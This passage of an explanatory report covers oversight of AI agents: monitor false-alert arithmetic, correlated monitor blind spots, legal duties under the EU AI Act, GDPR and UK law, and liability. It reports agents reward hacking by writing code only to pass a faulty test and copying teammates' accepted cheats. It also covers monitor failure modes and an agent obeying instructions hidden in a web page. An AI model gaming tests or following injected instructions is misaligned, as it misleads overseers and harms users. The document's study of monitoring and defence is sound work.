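*false alerts = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000*

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is true. The monitor is far more likely to flag a harmful action than a harmless one, but there are 9,999 harmless actions for every harmful one. Statisticians call the share of harmful actions the base rate, and when it is this low, the false-alert rate largely determines whether people can use the monitor:

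| Harmless actions flagged | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

At five minutes each, the alerts in the first row take 84 hours to review, a day's work for about 11 people. The company could raise the threshold, but would then usually miss more harm. If a higher threshold cut the false alerts to 100 and the true ones to six, the reviews would take about nine hours, but three more harmful actions would get through every day. Giving the monitor better information, such as the customer's original request, could reduce false alerts without missing more harm.

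A true alert also helps only if the reviewer recognises it as true. If reviewers recognise half of the harmful actions they see, the company stops at most 4.5 of the 10 harmful actions, even though its monitor catches 90% of them. Reviewers may do worse when more than a hundred alerts in a row can be false, for the same reasons they tire of approval requests.

### Why two monitors can miss the same harm

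A company might add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on how often the second monitor fails on exactly those cases:

*chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed*

If each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and their failures are independent, both miss 1%. With 10 harmful actions a day, that is about 37 a year. If the failures are correlated, many more get through:

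| Share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses | Harmful actions that both miss | Misses per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 37 |
| 30% | 3% | 110 |
| 50% | 5% | 183 |
| 100% | 10% | 365 |

Monitors' failures are likely to be correlated when the monitors share something important. Models trained on much the same text may have learned the same mistaken medical advice. Models that read the same log all lack any facts the log leaves out. In the earlier example of a woman whose kidneys are failing, the prescription agent recommends metformin because it has no access to her hospital test. A monitor that reads the same record will find nothing wrong, however good it is. If both monitors come from one vendor, a faulty update can weaken them on the same day.

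Adding more monitors of the same kind does not fix the blind spots they share. Suppose 8% of harmful actions are of a kind that no model can recognise from the log, and each monitor independently misses another 2%, for a total of 10%. Two monitors together would still miss just over 8%, and four would miss about 8%. If all their misses were independent, four monitors would together miss only one harmful action in 10,000.

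The second monitor also raises false alerts. If the company reviews every action that either monitor flags, and the monitors' false alerts are independent, false alerts rise from about 1,000 to about 1,990 a day. With the shared blind spot, the company reviews about 990 more false alerts a day to catch one more harmful action every five days.

Reviewers could instead check only the actions that both monitors flag. If the monitors' errors were independent, that would leave 10 false alerts a day and about eight true ones. But two similar models will probably flag many of the same harmless actions. If the second monitor also flags half of the first one's false alerts, reviewers will still get 500 false alerts a day.

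A second monitor is more useful if it works differently from the first or has different information. The Financial Stability Board similarly says that benchmarking, in which a firm compares one system's output with another's, helps most when the other system uses different data or methods. For the metformin renewal, a simple program that looks up the latest kidney result would add more safety than another language model that reads the agent's notes. A company can measure how much the two monitors' misses overlap by planting harmful actions and counting how many of the first monitor's misses the second one catches.

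Agreement between AI agents can also make people less careful. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 articles and identified such agreement as one reason clinicians defer to AI instead of using their own judgement. A doctor who sees that both the agent and its monitor approved a renewal may mistake this for two independent opinions when both relied on the same incomplete record.

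### Misbehaviour that spreads between agents

The calculations so far treat each harmful action as a separate event, but agents that work together can influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. Some agents instead broke their instructions by writing code designed only to pass the test.

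In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

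These results matter for staffing as well as safety. If harmful actions were independent and averaged 10 a day, the chance of 30 or more on a given day would be less than one in a million. If agents copy one another, a company could have several quiet weeks and then far more than 30 harmful actions in one day. A review team staffed for the average day would fall behind, much as Waymo's remote assistants did during the San Francisco blackout.

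Clustering also makes alerts more reliable. When 44% of the agents in a group are cheating, a monitor with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate is right in about 99% of its alerts, compared with fewer than 1% in the earlier example. After confirming one case of cheating, a company should therefore lower the alert threshold for every agent that has seen the same work.

In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. The rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing one. Few agents cheated when the record held only honest work, so removing rejected cheats from the record would probably work better than labelling them.

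Two other findings suggest how a company could respond to an alert. In networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% in networks where they stayed silent. Restarting an agent may also help. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record.

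All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often such cheating would start by itself in a bank or a clinic. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments are strong evidence that agents in one system may not fail independently. They did not test whether two monitors miss the same cheats, so they do not show which row of the table on joint misses is realistic.

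### Results from banks, hospitals and vehicle fleets

The clearest result from a bank comes from using AI to monitor payments rather than AI agents. The Asian Banker describes a case study from the Financial Stability Board's draft, in which a large international bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day from card payments, online payments and digital banking. An AI agent proposes new fraud detection rules, and the bank's analysts approve each one before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses in the first half of the 2026 financial year were more than 20% lower than in the same period a year earlier.

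The agent may not have caused all of the improvement, because comparing two periods cannot separate its effect from other changes at the bank or among fraudsters. The article also gives no false-alert rate, so the number of honest customers who had a payment blocked is unknown. The division of work is still instructive. The analysts review rules, each of which may apply to millions of payments, so they can spend hours on each rule and test it on past payments first.

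The best measurements of monitors that watch agents come from programming. The automated check in Anthropic's coding agent stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did, and Vaid's reviewer rejected all but one of the cheats. Monitoring may be unusually easy in programming because the monitor can read the whole command or program, but much of what determines whether a prescription is safe may be missing from the agent's log.

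Comparable figures for hospitals and driverless fleets are hard to find. Xie and colleagues list continuous monitoring of agents' interactions among the remedies that other researchers have proposed, but their review is qualitative and does not estimate how much harm this prevents. Waymo has a simple fleet monitor that sends an alert when requests for help suddenly rise, which only requires software to count the requests. Detecting that one car has mistaken a closed lane for an open one is much harder.

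The Asian Banker reports that some securities regulators are also experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems. These regulators are members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, which calls the approach "AI as a judge".

### What monitoring costs, and who checks the monitor

Cost is a strong argument for AI monitoring. Reviewing all 100,000 actions by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 1,100 people and cost $500,000 a day at $60 an hour. Reviewing only the monitor's 1,009 alerts would cost about $5,000. If the monitor costs one cent per action, the total is about $6,000.

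Few companies would review every action, so it is fairer to compare the monitor's alerts with a random sample of the same size. People who checked 1,009 random actions a day would find a harmful one about every ten days. If they checked the same number of alerts instead, those would include nine harmful actions every day. Reviewing a monitor's alerts can therefore be a very good use of people's time, even when most of the alerts are false.

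Critics of automated monitoring reply that it only moves the problem, because people must now be able to tell whether the monitor works. As with Utah's monthly samples, checking some of the actions the monitor did not flag can reveal common problems but is slow to find rare ones. In this example, the monitor misses one harmful action a day among the roughly 99,000 it leaves unflagged. Auditors who check 500 of these a day would find a harmful one about once every 200 days.

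Organisations can measure how well a monitor works much sooner by planting errors, a method they can also use to test human reviewers. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 planted harmful actions, its true detection rate for actions of that kind is probably between 84% and 96%. The people who invent the test cases need to know the work and how agents go wrong if the cases are to be realistic, and they should not be the people who built the system. The Financial Stability Board recommends giving responsibility for monitoring to staff who did not design or develop the system, because they are likely to be more objective.

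At five minutes each, the 500 daily audits take about 42 hours, which is work for five or six people, and the planted cases take more time. This adds substantially to the 11 people who review alerts, but the company still needs far fewer than the 1,100 people it would take to review every action, so cost is a poor reason to leave these checks out. An alert about the address agent should also list the records the agent opened and link to the customer's request, instead of giving only a score, so that people can check it.

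A test result can also go out of date. According to the final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. The monitor can change too, because outside suppliers may replace the model behind a product without adequate notice, according to the board's draft. A company that runs the same 100 planted cases every week would notice if the monitor suddenly caught only 70. It could then go back to requiring human approval for the riskiest actions until the supplier fixes the problem.

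## Legal duties of oversight and who is held responsible

The law requires human oversight for some AI systems, so organisations can't decide whether to provide it based on cost alone. The most detailed requirements are in the European Union's AI Act, which divides the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, such as a hospital or bank, which uses it. The overseer is usually an employee of the deployer. The Act's two main articles on oversight place no duties on that person directly, but professional rules and criminal law still can.

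### What Article 14 requires of developers

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

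The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

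The fifth paragraph covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act does not require this double check in medicine or lending.

This list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. It sets no minimum review time per case or minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a provider could supply every listed feature to a reviewer who has only ten seconds per case. The duty concerning automation bias is also weak, because awareness does not eliminate the bias. In the Pakistani trial, deliberate errors misled even the AI-trained physicians.

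### What Article 26 requires of hospitals and banks

The deployer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which has 12 paragraphs:

| Paragraph | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Use the system according to its instructions |
| 2 | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 3 | Meet its other legal duties too (it may organise its own staff and resources) |
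| 4 | Make sure that input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| 5 | Monitor the system, suspend it and tell the authorities if it may pose a risk, and report serious incidents immediately |
| 6 | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 7 | Tell workers before using the system in their workplace |
| 8 | Register its use, if it is a public authority |
| 9 | Use the provider's information in any data protection assessment |
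| 10 | Obtain authorisation for certain police searches that use biometric identification |
| 11 | Tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them |
| 12 | Cooperate with the authorities |

The second paragraph matters most for oversight. The article doesn't define "support", which could include enough staff and enough time for each case. The fifth paragraph makes a manual backup more valuable, because a clinic that must suspend its agent still has patients who need prescriptions. Banks can meet the basic monitoring duty by following existing financial governance rules, but they still have to appoint competent overseers.

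Breaches of the high-risk rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*. They cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. After an accident, it will also matter how closely the human overseer followed the provider's instructions, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

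### Which systems the duties reach, and when

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the new dates, and McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists the financial and emergency uses:

| System | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices that need an independent safety assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
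| Emergency triage, or eligibility for public healthcare | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in the management of road traffic | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Driverless cars, trains and drones | Not directly | – |
| Credit scoring, or risk and pricing in life and health insurance | Yes, if they concern individuals | 2 December 2027 |
| Fraud detection, trading and payments to suppliers | Generally no | – |

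Robotaxis can kill people, but Articles 14 and 26 do not cover them because the Act leaves vehicles to separate EU legislation. Regulators must take Article 14 into account when they write new vehicle rules, but they need not consider Article 26. A prescription-renewal agent would probably count as a medical device. The Commission may limit Article 14 for such devices where medical law already gives equal protection, and must specify any such limits by August 2027. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so hospitals would keep their duties even if developers lost some of theirs.

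Small differences in purpose can decide whether a system counts as high-risk. In an example from the European Commission, software that invites women to have mammograms is high-risk if it also evaluates whether they are eligible, but generally not if it only identifies people who need preventive care.

The delay was mainly due to a lack of technical standards, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that they had published only the quality management standard for high-risk systems and had not finished the one that covers human oversight.

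If a system is already on the market when the duties begin, they apply to it only after a significant change to its design. A bank that installs credit-scoring software in November 2027 could therefore use it unchanged for years without having to meet them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the duties that apply to an agent depend on what it does. An agent that pays invoices is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it judges people's creditworthiness. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. *Regulating AI Agents* goes further and finds the oversight provisions ill-suited to any system intended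 to work largely without people. That seems too sweeping, because one of those provisions requires a stop button, which is at least as useful for an agent as for a program that gives advice.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

Data protection law already imposes a separate test. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* gives three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to decisions of this kind.

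A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person reviews it. European regulators' guidance requires the review to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with effect from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

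The same Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An unused override button would be enough to keep a decision out of that category, but would not be enough on its own under the test for banks.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. Stevens & Bolton explain that, under the draft, a reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the automated output and be able to override it; rubber-stamping does not count. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as "forthcoming" in November. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found that organisations were applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

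### A loan refused in ten seconds

Suppose a bank's AI system gives a loan applicant a low score and recommends refusal. An employee looks at both and confirms the refusal after ten seconds.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated significant decisions | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed with safeguards, but restricted if they use sensitive data such as health records |
| Is the ten-second refusal solely automated? | Probably | Probably |
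| Consequence | The bank needs an exception, and must also provide safeguards | The bank must provide safeguards |

A ten-second review is strong evidence that the employee is rubber-stamping the system's decision, but it isn't proof. An employee can see in ten seconds that an applicant is under 18 and refuse the loan for that reason. If the refusal depends on a score built from hundreds of pieces of data, ten seconds is too short to understand the score, let alone challenge it. A regulator could also check how often employees override the system and whether they can open the applicant's file.

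The safeguards in both systems include the right to comment, to contest the decision and to have a person intervene. The bank has an incentive to treat its employee's review as meaningful, because if the review counts as such, the decision is no longer solely automated and the applicant loses those particular rights. A poor review that passes as meaningful could therefore deprive the applicant of a better one.

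Suppose the bank refuses 2,000 applications a day. Spending ten seconds confirming each refusal takes about 5.6 hours of staff time. If the bank instead treats the refusals as automated, and 5% of applicants contest them, staff have 100 cases to review. At six minutes each, that takes 10 hours. Everyone who objects gets a proper review for less than twice the staff time. However, nobody looks at the other 1,900 refusals, and some of those applicants may have had a good case but not known how to make it.

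From December 2027, the AI Act's rules on credit scoring will apply whether or not an employee confirms the result, so a bank will not be able to avoid its duties by adding a confirmation step. The exception for older systems will still apply.

### American medical software

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on clinical decision support, which is software that advises health professionals. Under a 2016 law, this software is not a medical device, and so needs no FDA review, if it meets four criteria:

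1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
3. It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

Under the revision, the FDA also no longer intends to enforce its device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

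The fourth criterion concerns what the software lets a doctor do, and doesn't require the developer to show that doctors catch its errors. Biro's simulation showed that doctors can miss errors in a draft even when they are free to correct it. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, or an agent that sends a prescription without a professional's decision. The guidance doesn't explain how anyone should oversee such an agent, and a state waiver like Utah's cannot lift federal device rules.

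### Naming a senior person in finance

Financial regulators put more of the responsibility on managers. Under guidelines that Singapore's MAS proposed in November 2025, a financial institution's board and senior management would answer for its AI risks. The institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rate each by its potential impact, complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Riskier uses would need stronger controls, including human oversight. MAS can consider compliance when it assesses an institution, although such guidelines are not law. An accompanying handbook, written with 24 banks, insurers and other partners, advises firms to define clear roles for supervising AI, according to RegTech Analyst's *MAS releases AI risk management toolkit for finance*.

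The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, makes named individuals answerable for parts of a firm. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager personally, but only if they show the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. No senior role is specifically for AI, so responsibility for an AI agent falls to whoever runs the business area or technology it belongs to.

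In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank managed its main supplier adequately. TSB itself had already paid £48.65 million in fines and £32.7 million in compensation to customers. The personal fine gives other managers a reason to check a supplier's assurances before relying on them.

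### When the overseer takes the blame

A rule that requires human oversight also makes it easy to blame the overseer. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator can instead protect the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame. Melanie Fink, a scholar of EU law, warns that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures they had little chance of preventing.

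In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not correctly identify her or predict her path. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for doing too little about drivers' complacency with automation. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

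Vasquez was partly to blame, because she could have watched the road. But Uber had given her alone a monotonous job that people do badly, and only she received a criminal sentence. The case supports Elish's point about how blame is distributed, but not the stronger claim that the overseer could not have done anything.

Even a conscientious reviewer can be blamed unfairly. Suppose a doctor reviews 40,000 prescription renewals a year from an agent that makes a serious error in one of every thousand. If the doctor catches 90% of the 40 errors, a far higher share than most reviewers caught in the medical experiments, four dangerous prescriptions a year still go out with the doctor's approval. To judge the doctor fairly, investigators would need to ask what a competent doctor could have noticed with the same time and information.

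Doctors may also face blame for ignoring AI. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, discuss when professionals can reasonably be expected to use a proven AI tool. Once that expectation exists, a doctor who overrides the tool and turns out to be wrong will have to justify the decision, so agreeing with the tool is safer for the doctor's career. Tambone and colleagues argue that real oversight requires a person who is competent and independent of the machine, not just formally present.

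Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, a person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car will generally be immune from prosecution for how it drives. The company behind the self-driving system will be responsible instead. The person must still take over when the car properly signals them to, so the immunity is fair only if the car gives enough warning.

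### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argues as follows:

1. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors and correct its biases.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
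3. The requirement therefore gives a false sense of security, and lets governments adopt flawed algorithms that they might otherwise have to justify or reject.
4. It also lets agencies and developers shift responsibility to the people who use the algorithm.

The experiments on human approval support the second step, though their results vary greatly with the task. The third step is harder to prove because nobody can observe which systems a government would have rejected without the promise of oversight. Utah's officials did use this reasoning, however, when they cited physicians' approval in refusing to suspend the prescription pilot. Data protection law can have the same effect, since adding a reviewer may free a bank from the rules on automated decisions.

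Green would still allow people to oversee algorithms, but he proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review this case before the agency proceeds. A planted-error test could supply some of that evidence. If reviewers stopped only 10 of 100 planted errors, the agency would have to find a better safeguard or give up the system. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires such a test.

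### Why someone still has to answer

The main reply to Green, Fink and Elish is that a person harmed by an AI system needs somebody who can explain the decision and reverse it. A woman refused a loan needs one person at the bank who can reopen her file, and it helps her little to learn that the bank shares responsibility with a software company and a model developer. The UK's right to human intervention is meant to give people access to someone who can review their case.

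That person could be a senior manager rather than the employee who clicked. The objections concern people with responsibility but little control, whereas a senior manager can decide how many cases each reviewer gets, what the screen shows and whether the agent runs at all. Such a manager is also well placed to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. The ICO has suggested registering each AI agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). If that owner is a junior employee who cannot switch the agent off, the register will only show whom to blame.

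### When a customer's own agent pays the wrong person

A company is usually held responsible when its own AI system makes a mistake with a customer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Responsibility is less clear when the agent acts on the customer's behalf.

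Suppose a man gives his AI agent his banking password and tells it to buy a washing machine for up to $500. The agent sends $3,000 to the wrong seller. Under the US rules on electronic payments, a bank must generally refund most of an unauthorised transfer if the customer reports it promptly. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave his password to the person who made it and had not told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. So the man would probably bear the loss, unless he could recover it from the seller or the agent's developer.

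The doubt arises because these rules refer to a "person", meaning a human being or an organisation. An AI agent is neither, although the company that runs it is an organisation. It is also unclear how the rules apply if an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and the agent follows it. The bank could argue that the customer gave the agent access, while the customer could argue that the attacker made the payment. Terms like Wells Fargo's, under which customers use agents at their own risk, cannot remove a consumer's legal right to a refund, but that right applies only if the transfer was unauthorised. These consumer rules also don't protect a business such as the furniture maker, which must rely largely on its contract with the bank and on commercial law.

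In the EU and the UK, liability for a payment depends on whether the customer consented to it. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment unless the customer was grossly negligent with their security details. It is unclear whether giving a password to a widely used AI agent counts as gross negligence. Since 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme was designed for people who are deceived, so it is unclear how it applies when a fraudster deceives only the agent.

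The customer may have little recourse against the agent's developer. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, let people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses. The customer would have to rely on his contract with the developer, which may limit what the developer has to pay.

A record of the agent's authority would settle many of these disputes. If the bank could see that the limit was $500, it could block the $3,000 payment and would have little excuse for sending it. If the agent instead paid $450 for a machine that never arrived, the payment would be within its authority, and the customer's claim would be against the seller. With only a shared password, the bank cannot tell these cases apart.
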